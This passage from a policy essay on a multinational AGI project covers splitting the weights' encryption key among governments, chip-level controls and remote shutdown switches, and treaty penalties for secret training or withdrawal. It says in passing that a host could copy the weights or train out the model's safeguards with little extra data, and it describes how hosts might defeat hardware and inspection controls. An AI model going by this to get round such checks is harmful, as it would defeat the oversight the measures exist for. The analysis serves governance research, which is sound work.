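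Adding hosts also adds places where the weights can leak. If each host had a 1% chance per year of secretly copying the model, the annual risk would be 1% with one host and 8.6% with nine.

Training one model across both halves would not solve this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines in several continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. The most common ones also keep a full copy of the weights at every site, so they would spread the chips without hiding the model from any host.

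### Splitting the key among nine governments

The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes, so the project would encrypt the file once and divide only the key, a number of up to 78 digits. In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, Forethought suggests dividing it with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In this k-of-n scheme, n parties each hold one share of the key. Any k of them can recover the key together, but fewer than k learn nothing about it from their shares.

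For a small example, let any two of three members, A, B and C, be able to recover a secret number between 0 and 10. The secret is 7. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and works out 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

| Member | x | 7 + 3x | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 5 |

If A and C pool their shares, they can see that the value goes from 10 to 5 in two equal steps. Only remainders after division by 11 count, so 5 is equivalent to 16, and the value rises by 6, or 3 per step. One step back from A's share of 10 gives the secret, 7. B alone knows only the number 2. The secret could be 0 if the random number was 1, or 1 if the random number was 6. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one random number, so B has learned nothing about the secret.

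A six-of-nine scheme works the same way with five random numbers, which multiply x, x², x³, x⁴ and x⁵. Any six shares are enough to work out these numbers and the secret, but with only five, every possible secret is still equally likely. Three governments could lose their shares without locking the project out of its own model. Whoever creates the key could keep a copy, but the parties can use cryptographic methods to generate it jointly, so that nobody ever holds all of it.

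The United States would have 52% of the votes but only one of the nine key shares. Six allies could therefore unlock the weights without it, although together they might hold only about 11% of the votes. The eight allies can form 37 groups of six or more. If the United States had seized its data centres, the allies could open their own copy and carry on. But they could also do this while the United States was keeping every promise, and American negotiators would quickly notice that.

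The United States would probably ask for more shares. The project could divide the key into 12 shares, give four to the United States and one to each ally, and require nine to unlock the model. The United States would still need five allies, but the eight allies together could not unlock the model without it. This is closer to the voting rule for major decisions, under which the other members cannot reach two-thirds without the United States because it holds 52% of the votes. But a host that broke the agreement could then keep the allies out of the model by withholding its shares, which defeats much of the purpose. The six-of-nine rule looks better for the allies but is harder to get the United States to accept.

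### Copying a model while it runs

The split key mainly protects backups and stored models, because encryption protects weights only while they are not in use. Chips need the weights in readable form to calculate with them, so a model that serves customers is open to copying whenever it is running. During a training run, which may last for months, there is no finished file to encrypt. A host that wanted the weights could copy them during training, or wait until six founders had agreed to put the model into use.

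A host with the weights would have a copy of the model and could also train out limits the council had voted for, including a rule that the model must not be loyal to any one country. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers have removed models' safeguards this way, using relatively few extra training examples and keeping the full capabilities.

The obvious remedy is a chip that decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area. Nvidia's H100 already has such an area, called a trusted execution environment, which should keep out even the machine's owner. Ansari reports that existing versions did not cover work spread over many chips, which frontier training requires, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would.

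*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, with a tamper-proof case around the chip and a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. Weights would leave the case only in encrypted form, and might be decryptable only on other named chips. A quorum of states could set the rules. With such chips, six founders could approve a use of the model without anyone seeing the key. According to the paper, several technical problems remain.

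A sealed chip is hardest to protect from the host country, which has the chip on its own territory, national laboratories and plenty of time. Ansari thinks that states can cut chips open and read or alter their circuits, but cannot do this to thousands of chips. That difficulty helps protect a limit on computing power, because the host would have to remove the limit from one chip after another. It does less to protect a secret key that every chip in a cluster holds, because opening one chip may be enough to get it.

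Ansari therefore proposes a more modest standard, taken from nuclear inspections, under which tampering has to leave evidence. This would deter a host from secretly copying the weights, but it would not stop one that had already decided to take over openly.

Ansari thinks a back door inserted while the chips are being designed or made is a more serious threat. This is a problem for the plan's foreign half, because Washington might have a way into the data centres in Japan and Germany if American companies also design the chips they use.

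### Who can use the switch

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) regard cutting the power as a reliable last resort, since one switch-off point can serve every chip in a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says outsiders could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw or by thermal imaging, and advises against putting important non-AI computing in the same building.

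But Koopmanschap and Barten assume that inspectors have continuous access to the chips, and they do not address sovereignty. A host that decided to seize a data centre would expel the inspectors and turn the power back on.

A switch for shutting down the chips must work remotely if it is to be effective against the host. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small circuits on each chip need a newly signed licence at intervals, and the chip stops working when its allowance runs out. The founders could shut down the chips simply by not signing new licences. If licences lasted a week, a host that seized the site could use the chips for at most a week. In a variant, chips would drop to 1% of normal performance instead of stopping.

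MacAskill's plan does not specify how many founders it would take to shut the data centres down. If any one of the nine can do it, and each misuses the switch with a probability of 2% a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misuse a year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. The project would lose its computers without good reason about once every six years. Requiring more founders to agree reduces this risk, but it also makes the switch less likely to work if the host defects by seizing the project or otherwise undermining its purpose. Allies that depend on American protection and chips might hesitate. The last two columns of the table show the probability that enough of the eight allies would act, if each acts independently with a probability of 50% or 30%.

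| Founders needed | Misuse in a year | Works if each ally acts 50% of the time | Works if each ally acts 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 96% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 86% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 64% | 19% |

Requiring two founders to agree before the switch is used looks like the best choice here. It makes misuse about thirteen times rarer and leaves the switch fairly dependable. Governments do not act independently, though. Two friendly governments might misuse the switch together, so the 1.3% estimate is probably too low, but they might also encourage each other to act in a real emergency.

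The harm from misuse depends on what the switch does. A lapsed licence might delay the project by a few days. If the switch destroyed the hardware, one mistake could cost billions, since the Centre for Future Generations' budget allots €18 billion to chips and the connections between them. The switch should therefore be reversible, but not by the host alone.

MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches, and describes a milder version suggested by Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. The strength of this threat would depend on how the founders divided the chips. If ownership followed investment, the United States would own 78% and each ally about 3%. The eight allies together could then destroy only 22% of the chips, a loss that a determined host might accept.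 If the allies instead owned the half of the chips outside the United States, they could destroy that half, but the American half would keep running.

### How far the hardware has come

Ansari rated 20 hardware controls in April 2026 on a four-point scale that runs from usable now, through near-term and in need of research, to speculative. The controls that could bind a host are mostly at the wrong end:

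| Control | Rating | Main problem with a hostile host |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Usable now | The host can expel them |
| Sealed execution that proves what a chip is running | Needs research | The host can attack the chips physically |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research | New chips take years to design and make |
| Remote disabling | Needs research, politically speculative | States resist giving others such power |
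| Signatures from several governments to start a training run | Speculative | No prototype exists |

Belfield also lists the last of these among the features states could require of advanced chips, and accepts that on-chip features take time to develop. Ansari lists open questions, starting with who holds the signing keys and what happens when one government doesn't answer. Making a run wait would give the silent government a veto, but going ahead would give the others a reason to ignore that government.

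Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough chips contained them. Counting from April 2026, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and 2034. A joint project might be quicker, because the second four years are the time needed to replace chips worldwide. If it bought its own chips, it could insist on the new type from the start, provided a manufacturer would make them for one customer. Even so, it could hardly have them before 2028, so a project founded now would have to do its first training runs without them.

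### Owners instead of locks

Bostrom would rely instead on the host's promise not to nationalise the AGI company, and on shareholders in many countries who would lose out if the host seized it. The host would also promise not to impose special punitive taxes on the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. If it broke these promises, other governments could, as a last resort, seize the company's data centres on their own territory. Bostrom also mentions that several parties acting together might be able to disable the hardware remotely, so his approach could include a version of MacAskill's switches.

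None of this has to wait for a new chip, which is its great advantage. The June episode also gives this approach some support. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Commercial pressure seems to have helped end the order within three weeks, before an arbitration panel would have finished choosing its members.

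But property rights don't protect against the power that Washington used in June. Bostrom would let the host block products it considers unsafe, and even stop the development of better models until the company meets the host's standards. The host might also restrict sales abroad. In the June case, Anthropic's shareholders kept all their shares, but foreign customers still lost access to the model.

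Investors are also less reliable allies than Bostrom's argument requires. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, yet its researchers found the way around Fable's safeguards. A government determined to nationalise could divide the owners further by compensating its own citizens and giving foreigners nothing.

Taxes are another gap. In the discussion under the posted version of Bostrom's paper, an extra 10% tax on gains above a trillion dollars counts as compatible with the model, while rates close to 100% count as confiscation. There is no obvious line between the two, so a host could tax away much of the profit and still claim to have kept its word.

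Dispersed ownership therefore protects a member's income much better than its access. That may be enough for a government that joins to make money, but not for one whose hospitals and cyber defences run on the model.

A host that overrides its partners does suffer for it later. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that the June order fuels ambitions in many countries to control their own AI, which is bad for American exporters. Such losses build up over years, so a government that expected to gain sole control of AGI within months would probably give them little weight.

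## Unpaid dues, secret training and other breaches

The worst breach would be for a host to seize the data centres, but most breaches will be much smaller. Late payment is the mildest. Late delivery of parts does more harm, because other members' work may depend on them. A leak of the model weights is worse still, because nobody can undo the harm. Secretly training a rival model is even worse, at least in a project whose members have promised to stop their own frontier training, since that promise is much of what they are paying for. The older organisations have plenty of experience with late payments and late parts. For secret training, the nearest parallel is the IAEA's struggle with secret nuclear programmes.

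### Unpaid dues

At CERN, a member loses its vote once its unpaid contributions exceed the total it owes for the current year and the year before. If a member owes €100 million every year and stops paying in 2028, its debt at the end of 2029 is exactly two years' dues, so it keeps its vote until 2030. If it instead pays half its dues each year from 2028, it keeps its vote until 2032. Under the same rule, in an AI project costing €10.5 billion a year, a member with Germany's share at CERN could owe about €4.3 billion and still vote on the next training run.

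The council can let a member in arrears keep voting if the cause is beyond the member's control, but this takes two-thirds of all members. The rule on arrears also applies to each programme separately, so a member can lose its vote on one accelerator and keep it on the others. Read literally, the rule even helps the debtor a little, because its missing vote has the same effect as a vote against on decisions that need two-thirds of all members.

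The IAEA has a similar rule. In September 2026, arrears prevented one of its board's 35 governors from voting on whether to report Iran to the Security Council, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The result was 23 to 3, so the missing vote made no difference.

Suspending a large contributor's votes does little when its parliament has cut the money. In December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement took effect, the US Congress approved $10.7 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for ITER in 2008. The cut came from a general budget dispute and was unrelated to ITER's conduct. The United States kept its seat and its votes, the other six members waited, and Congress provided $124 million the following year.

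ITER could absorb the cut because it had hardly started building. The same 93% cut in the US payment would cripple MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would provide 78% of the money until outsiders buy shares, so the project would lose about 72% of its budget. No penalty would replace that money in time, so advance payment would work better. If every member put a year's dues into a shared account before the first training run, the project would have a year to find other investors or shrink its plans.

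Another simple remedy for a project that sells equity is to cancel the shares a member has not paid for. The member's votes and share of the profits would then fall without anyone having to accuse it of wrongdoing. The draft treaty has no such rule, but one would be easy to add.

### Late delivery

ITER can charge a member for having a missing part made elsewhere, but in one of the project's worst delays the members moved the work to another member instead. The reactor's vacuum vessel is a steel ring made of nine sectors. Europe was to make seven and South Korea two, but European production fell behind, and in 2016 the members transferred two sectors to Korea. Korea delivered its fourth sector in 2024, the same year the first European one reached the site. No member lost a vote over the delay. The transfer probably saved some time, but it depended on a second factory that could already make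 the part.

Computing capacity is easier to replace than a 440-tonne piece of steel, provided somebody has some to spare. An AI project could make a late member rent equivalent capacity until its own chips arrive. For the member that promised 40,000 superchips worth €2.6 billion, a year's rent would cost €1.4 billion at an illustrative price of €4 per superchip per hour. That is more than half the price of the chips, so the member would have a strong reason to deliver on time.

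Votes could be based on what members have delivered instead of what they have promised. If D, which has 12% of the votes in the five-member project, had delivered only half of its contribution, its share would fall to 6 out of 94, or 6.4%.

Export bans are the hard case because they can make a member late with its contribution through no fault of its own. This would happen to Japan if the United States stopped a shipment of chips to a data centre there. CERN's exception for causes beyond a member's control would fit, but if the government that imposed the ban is also a member, it should take on the debt.

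### Leaks

CERN publishes its results, so it has no penalty for leaking them. Urenco, the company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium together, had to keep its centrifuge designs secret. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied the designs and took them home in 1975. Pakistan used them to build its enrichment plant, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because the summons was faulty. The Netherlands stayed in Urenco after the leak and kept all its rights.

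Expelling the Netherlands would have punished its government for poor security without recovering any of the drawings. But a member has little reason to spend money on security if it suffers no consequences for carelessness. The treaty therefore needs different responses to a government that is careless with the weights and one that hands them over on purpose.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes escalating penalties for its "CERN for AI". The project could first suspend a member's voting rights, then restrict its access to sensitive technology, and finally expel it. The Centre says expulsion might be justified for breaches such as unauthorised technology transfer or deliberate obstruction of the project's mission. It criticises existing institutions for often lacking such rules, citing Russia's veto at the UN.

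The order of the ladder is wrong for leaks. Suspending a careless member's vote does not protect the weights it still holds, so the project should cut the member's access on the first day and deal with its vote later. Expulsion, the top step, is also hard to use against any of the five countries hosting data centres, because each has nearly €5 billion of the project's equipment on its soil and expelling it may mean losing the site.

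### Expelling a member

CERN's convention provides no penalty between suspending a member's vote and ending its membership. Under Article XIII, two-thirds of all members can expel a member that fails to fulfil its obligations. The article requires no warning period or hearing, although a dispute between members over the convention can go to the International Court of Justice. No state appears to have been expelled this way.

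CERN did not need the article to break with Russia, which was never a member. Russia was an observer, and its institutes worked at the laboratory under a cooperation agreement. The council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, and let the agreement expire on 30 November 2024. About 500 researchers with Russian affiliations could no longer take part in CERN's work. But the council kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre near Moscow in which Russia is the leading member.

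Russia remains a full member of ITER. The agreement has no expulsion procedure, and adding one would need the consent of all seven members. Russia also makes essential parts for the reactor, including a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across that left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022. The EU exempted cooperation under the ITER agreement from one of its main bans on funding Russian state bodies.

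CERN's members could cut Russia off without much harm to their own project, while ITER's members would have damaged their own machine by doing the same. Similarly, in an AI project, the country that supplies the chips or the chipmaking machines would be almost impossible to expel, while a country that contributed only cash could easily be expelled for a much smaller breach.

Russia had also not broken any of the laboratories' own rules. An AI treaty should settle in advance whether an invasion of a third country counts as a breach. Forethought's draft penalises cyberattacks and other aggression only when the victim is a member.

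### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The IAEA has the most developed procedure for dealing with a state that cheats:

1. Inspectors report what they found to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board decides by majority vote whether the state is in non-compliance and calls on it to put things right.
3. The Board reports the state to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
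4. The Board can also cut off the agency's help and demand the return of materials. Suspending a persistent violator's membership takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference.
5. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

No single government can block the Board, but any of five can block the only body with real power.

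In North Korea's case, 13 years passed between the first report to the Security Council and the first broad sanctions. In 1992 inspectors found that the country's plutonium did not match what it had declared. North Korea refused to open two waste sites, and the Board reported it to the council in April 1993. The council only asked it to cooperate. North Korea left the agency the next year, and the Board reported it again in 2003. The council imposed the sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

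The procedure worked faster with Iran, at least the first time. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed repeated sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A deal in 2015 suspended the sanctions.

That deal included a way around the veto. If a party complained of a serious Iranian breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could then use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The council was supposed to appoint a panel of experts by consensus to monitor the sanctions, but for a year it could not agree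 on the members. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the two countries vetoed an extension of the monitoring on 17 September 2026. Eleven of the 15 council members had voted for it. The snapback rule prevented a veto from stopping the sanctions' return, but it did not protect later decisions that needed a vote.

The current case began in June 2025, when the Board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, the United States later joined the attacks, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding. The council discussed the matter on 27 October, but the referral looked largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any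 sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Iran gives two reasons for refusing inspectors access. Its ambassador told the Board that the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible", and in November Iran added that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Western governments reply that no technical obstacle remains. In the last quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

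Military strikes stopped much of Iran's enrichment by destroying or badly damaging the three plants known to be operating. They also left the agency not knowing where the uranium is. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which the agency's head has said could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement to halt dangerous AI development would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and leave countries free to disrupt a forbidden project by other means. An attack on a secret data centre might similarly destroy the chips without the attackers knowing whether somebody had already copied the weights.

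### The Baruch Plan

The United States once tried to abolish the veto for this kind of breach. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier leading the negotiations for President Truman, presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The authority would have been more like MAGIC, the proposed AI monopoly, than like the later IAEA. Baruch insisted on swift punishment for violations and told the delegates, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

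The Soviet Union had several objections:

- The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Until then it alone would have them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the weapons and destroy their stocks.
- Inspectors would travel freely in a closed country.
- Without the veto, decisions would go to a majority, and in 1946 most members of the UN sided with Washington.

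At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The veto clause may have mattered less than it seemed. Stalin's bomb project was well under way, and he would probably have refused any plan that stopped it. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier draft that Baruch built on, disliked the clause because he thought it added nothing. He argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would know and would do whatever they thought necessary, whatever the voting rules. The earlier draft relied instead on warning, since a government that seized the authority's plants would still need many months to make bombs, and everyone would see it happening.

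Acheson's argument applies only partly to AI. The other members could easily notice a seized data centre but not a stolen copy of the weights, and in either case they would not have many months to respond.

### Good standing and the member with 52%

Forethought's plan relies on trade instead of a council of great powers. A country outside the project is in "good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above the size limit without permission, and has not attacked a member. A country that loses this status also loses its share of the profits, its access to the project's models and all AI-related trade.

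The lost dividend would be a small penalty. In the earlier example with $100 billion in annual profit, a country of 50 million people would forfeit about $58 million a year. The trade ban could be enormous, depending on what "AI-related" means. Once AI systems design or make most products, a ban would come close to a full embargo, and the countries imposing it would lose customers and suppliers too. A country not in good standing also loses the members' promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. This looks like a mistake, because losing that promise gives a government more reason to build its own model in secret.

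Good standing is meant for non-members, though the clause defining it in the draft treaty uses the word "members". For members who break the rules, the draft specifies only that enforcement is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. It lists no penalties and has no expulsion procedure.

The United States has 52% of the votes, so the other members together have at most 48% and could never reach the two-thirds that the draft treaty requires to punish it. At first, the United States would hold just over two-thirds of the votes that can be cast, so it could punish any other member on its own. The plan's summary requires the founders' consent, which protects the allies but still leaves the other members unable to punish the United States.

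One fix is to bar the accused member from voting. Suppose the United States is accused, the countries in good standing cast no votes and the eight allies hold equal shares. If nobody has bought the unsold shares, two-thirds of the remaining votes means six of the eight allies. If China has bought the whole 23%, the remaining votes total 38 points and a penalty needs at least 25⅓. China and any two allies would have 26¾, enough to sanction the United States, while all eight allies together could not do so without China. The United States would never agree to that rule. Also requiring the support of six of the eight remaining founders would stop China from imposing a penalty with only two allies, but China could still block one.

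The EU already bars the accused from voting when it considers suspending a member's rights for breaching its basic values. All the other governments must agree. When the EU opened cases against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, each promised to protect the other, and neither lost its vote. A two-thirds rule is less vulnerable to such pacts, but a large partner can still block a penalty. In the five-member AI project, the members other than A hold 60 points, so punishing A takes 40. B holds 25 of the 60, so the remaining three members, with 35, cannot punish A unless B agrees.

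Penalties have nevertheless sometimes made the United States comply. At the World Trade Organization, a ruling against a member stands unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it, and the winner may retaliate with its own tariffs. In November 2003 the organisation's appeal judges ruled against American tariffs on steel. The EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month. But the United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeal body has had too few to hear cases.

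The allies in an AI project would do better with a remedy they can use individually than with a vote they can't win. The treaty could let an independent panel rule on whether a member had broken it, and let each of the other members respond on its own, for instance by withholding its part of the encryption key or its chipmaking equipment. A member with 52% of the votes could still refuse to appoint panellists, so the treaty should require vacancies to be filled automatically.

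### What counts as secret training

Forethought sets a threshold of 10^27 operations for training models outside the project. A member that trains a model above it needs the project's approval and must accept oversight to check that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research.

The line now looks far too high. In December 2026 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A member could therefore have trained equivalent models with a tenth of the permitted amount, without needing to hide it. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figure bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing power, and added that it includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov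 replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even several times more would still be below the line.

The table shows how many chips a member would need for runs of various sizes. It assumes that a run lasts 100 days and that each Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is about 40% of its peak speed.

| Operations | H100 chips needed | What happens at this line |
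|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | Scher and colleagues require approval and monitoring above it |
| 10^24 | 290 | Scher and colleagues ban runs above it |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | Most Claude models of 2026 were below it |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | Forethought requires permission above it |

Even China would have struggled to break Forethought's rule with all the chips it had in October 2025. But a training run of 10^26 operations needs only a tenth as many chips as the rule allows, and could be mistaken for an ordinary customer's work in one of the planned European gigafactories.

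A much lower compute limit is harder to check. To enforce their ban, Scher and colleagues would require every group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, to be in a monitored building. That threshold makes sense because 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but it means inspecting universities and small companies. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two well-known open models, took four to five times 10^24 operations. Nine allies with a joint project might settle for a limit near 10^25, which about 2,900 H100s would reach in 100 days.

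A line set correctly today would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations could match today's 10^27 in a little over two years. Members could also avoid the line by training a small model on the answers of the project's own model, which takes little computing, or by adding abilities to an open model. The condition for good standing covers countries that have not "themselves" tried to train a large model, which leaves unclear whether a government answers for a private company on its territory. It should, because governments could otherwise run secret projects through companies.

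Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on a measurement of the model itself, its pretraining loss, which shows how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan shares the aim but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. It also can't expose a secret run, because measuring loss requires having the model.

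Scher and colleagues would detect secret training through people as well as chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is probably the best way to catch a hidden run of moderate size, since the team has to know what it is building even if its electricity use doesn't reveal the run.

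Catching a secret training run early matters more than punishing it harshly. Suppose a rival model is worth €50 billion to the member that trains it, and the penalty is €20 billion. If inspectors would catch the run in time to stop it, the member would lose the model as well, so it should expect to lose money by cheating if the chance of discovery is above 71%. If they would find out only afterwards, the member would keep the model and come out €30 billion ahead even if punishment were certain. Almost 15 months passed between the IAEA board's finding on Iran and the Security Council's first sanctions, long enough for four 100-day training runs.

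An AI project would therefore need penalties that start before the dispute is settled. If there were credible evidence that a member had done a forbidden training run, the project could suspend that member's access to the models and new chips at once, and lift the suspension only if the other members voted to. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran worked this way, but its weakness was that the next steps needed new votes. The treaty should set out those steps too, including who monitors the suspension.

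The draft also leaves it to the project to keep the threshold for secret training up to date. Changing the threshold is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could decide alone what counts as secret training, for itself and for everyone else. It could lower the threshold just after finishing a large training run of its own, or raise it just before starting one.

The founders could make any increase in the limit on training compute a major decision, and let the limit fall by two-thirds every year unless they vote to stop it. A limit of 10^26 operations would fall to about 10^24 after four years. A forbidden run would by then need only a few hundred chips, too few to find by watching data centres alone.

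## Withdrawal: notice, debts and what a leaver keeps

A member that finds the limits on training too strict may decide to withdraw, which means leaving by the treaty's procedure, instead of cheating. A complete withdrawal rule settles when a member may leave, how much notice it must give, what it still owes and what it keeps. The older organisations mostly settled the first two points clearly and were vaguer about the others. In an AI project, what a leaver owes and keeps matters more than when it leaves, because it might take the model with it.

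The table compares withdrawal rules in CERN's convention, the ITER agreement in the European Commission's decision, ESA's *Article XXIV* as published by JAXA, and the IAEA's statute. It also includes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

| Treaty | When a member may leave | Notice | What it still owes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
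| CERN | Seven years after the convention took effect | Until the end of the following year | Nothing specified | Nothing specified, but results are public |
| ITER | Ten years after the agreement took effect; the host never | Until the end of the following year | Its whole share of construction, plus dismantling if it leaves during operation | Licences to the project's inventions |
| ESA | Six years after the convention took effect | Until the end of the following year | Its share of contracts approved up to the year of notice, and compensation for lost ESA property on its territory | Rights acquired before it left |
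| IAEA | Five years after the statute took effect, or whenever it rejects an amendment | None | Dues for that year, and its contracts for agency projects | Nothing specified |
| NPT | When extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | Three months | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

At CERN, ITER and ESA, a government that gives notice of withdrawal on 31 December waits one year to leave, but waits two if it gives notice a day later.

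The debts differ much more. Suppose a project is building data centres for €24 billion, and a member that pays a quarter of the cost gives notice in March 2030. By the end of 2031 the project has spent €12 billion. It owes another €4 billion under contracts that the members approved by 2030, and has not contracted for the remaining €8 billion. Under the CERN, ESA and ITER rules, the member leaves at the end of 2031. CERN's convention sets no further payment, but the member still owes €1 billion under ESA's rule and €3 billion under ITER's. Under the IAEA's rule it could leave in March 2030 and owe only that year's dues.

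ESA and the leaver must also settle any further obligations together, which is a polite way of leaving the rest to bargaining.

ITER also has to pay for dismantling its radioactive reactor. The organisation builds up a fund for this during operation and eventually hands it over to France along with the reactor. A member that leaves during operation still owes its share. But under the schedule proposed in 2024, research operations start in 2034, so a member that gave notice in 2032 would be gone by the end of 2033 and would pay nothing for dismantling. An AI project would also have late costs, such as long power contracts and guarding old model weights, though a data centre is easier to dismantle than a reactor. The project's treaty should base a leaver's share of these costs on its years of membership, so that no member gains by leaving just before a deadline.

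### CERN's seven years

CERN's convention took effect on 29 September 1954, and Article XII lets a member give notice "after this Convention has been in force for seven years". It is unclear whether each member has to wait seven years or whether the period ran only once, from 1954. Article XVIII brings the convention into force separately for each later member. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register, lists those dates as 10 November 1959 for Austria and 28 December 1990 for Finland in its entry *Convention for the establishment of a European Organisation for Nuclear Research*. If each member has to wait seven years, Slovenia, which joined in June 2025, could not give notice until June 2032.

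The wording favours a single period for all members, since it refers to the convention and not to the member. CERN's practice also supports this reading. Yugoslavia gave formal notice on 29 September 1961, exactly seven years after the convention took effect, according to CERN's *Member states*. It had ratified only in February 1955, so a period counted from its own ratification would have run until February 1962.

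Spain's case also fits, though less clearly. Spain joined on 1 January 1961 and left on 31 December 1968, after giving notice in letters dated 8 August and 30 October. CERN's record doesn't give the year of the letters. If Spain sent them in 1967, CERN accepted notice from a country that had been a member for less than seven years. If it sent them in 1968, CERN let it leave a year earlier than the notice rule allows.

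The seven years almost certainly expired for everyone in 1961, so Slovenia could have given notice on its first day as a member and left at the end of 2026. An AI treaty meant to keep new members in for a few years should count that period from the day each one joins.

CERN's council can also set a minimum period of participation in a programme, and a spending limit for that period, by a two-thirds majority of all members. It can change either only if no participant votes against it, and Article XII makes withdrawal from CERN subject to these minimum periods. This looks like the best clause in the convention for an AI project to copy. Each training run could be a programme with its own minimum period and spending limit, so members would know before the run starts how long they are committed and how much they might have to pay.

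### Leaving after a cost overrun

A CERN member can also leave one programme and stay in the others, as long as it remains in at least one of the basic ones. An annex to ESA's convention lets a participant leave an optional programme when the accumulated cost overrun exceeds 20% of the budget. The withdrawal takes effect as soon as ESA's council receives notice. The leaver keeps the rights it has acquired but must still pay its share of contracts already approved for the current phase.

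The clause protects finance ministries from open-ended bills, which makes governments more likely to join. But it can also lead to one withdrawal after another. Suppose five members each promise €1 billion to a €5 billion programme, and the cost rises by 25% to €6.25 billion. Each member's share is now €1.25 billion. If one leaves after paying €0.5 billion, the other four have to cover €1.44 billion each. If a second leaves on the same terms, the last three have to cover €1.75 billion each, 75% more than they planned.

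ESA's members can prevent most of this by agreeing unanimously at the start that a leaver must pay its full share of the original budget. In the example, the last three would then pay about €1.42 billion each. An AI project should probably adopt this stricter rule for any run that has started, because a half-trained model is worth much less than half of a finished one. Before a run starts, an escape clause is more reasonable. For example, the statutes of JIV-ERIC, a European radio astronomy institute, let a member withdraw within six months of a vote to raise its dues.

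### Departures from CERN and ITER

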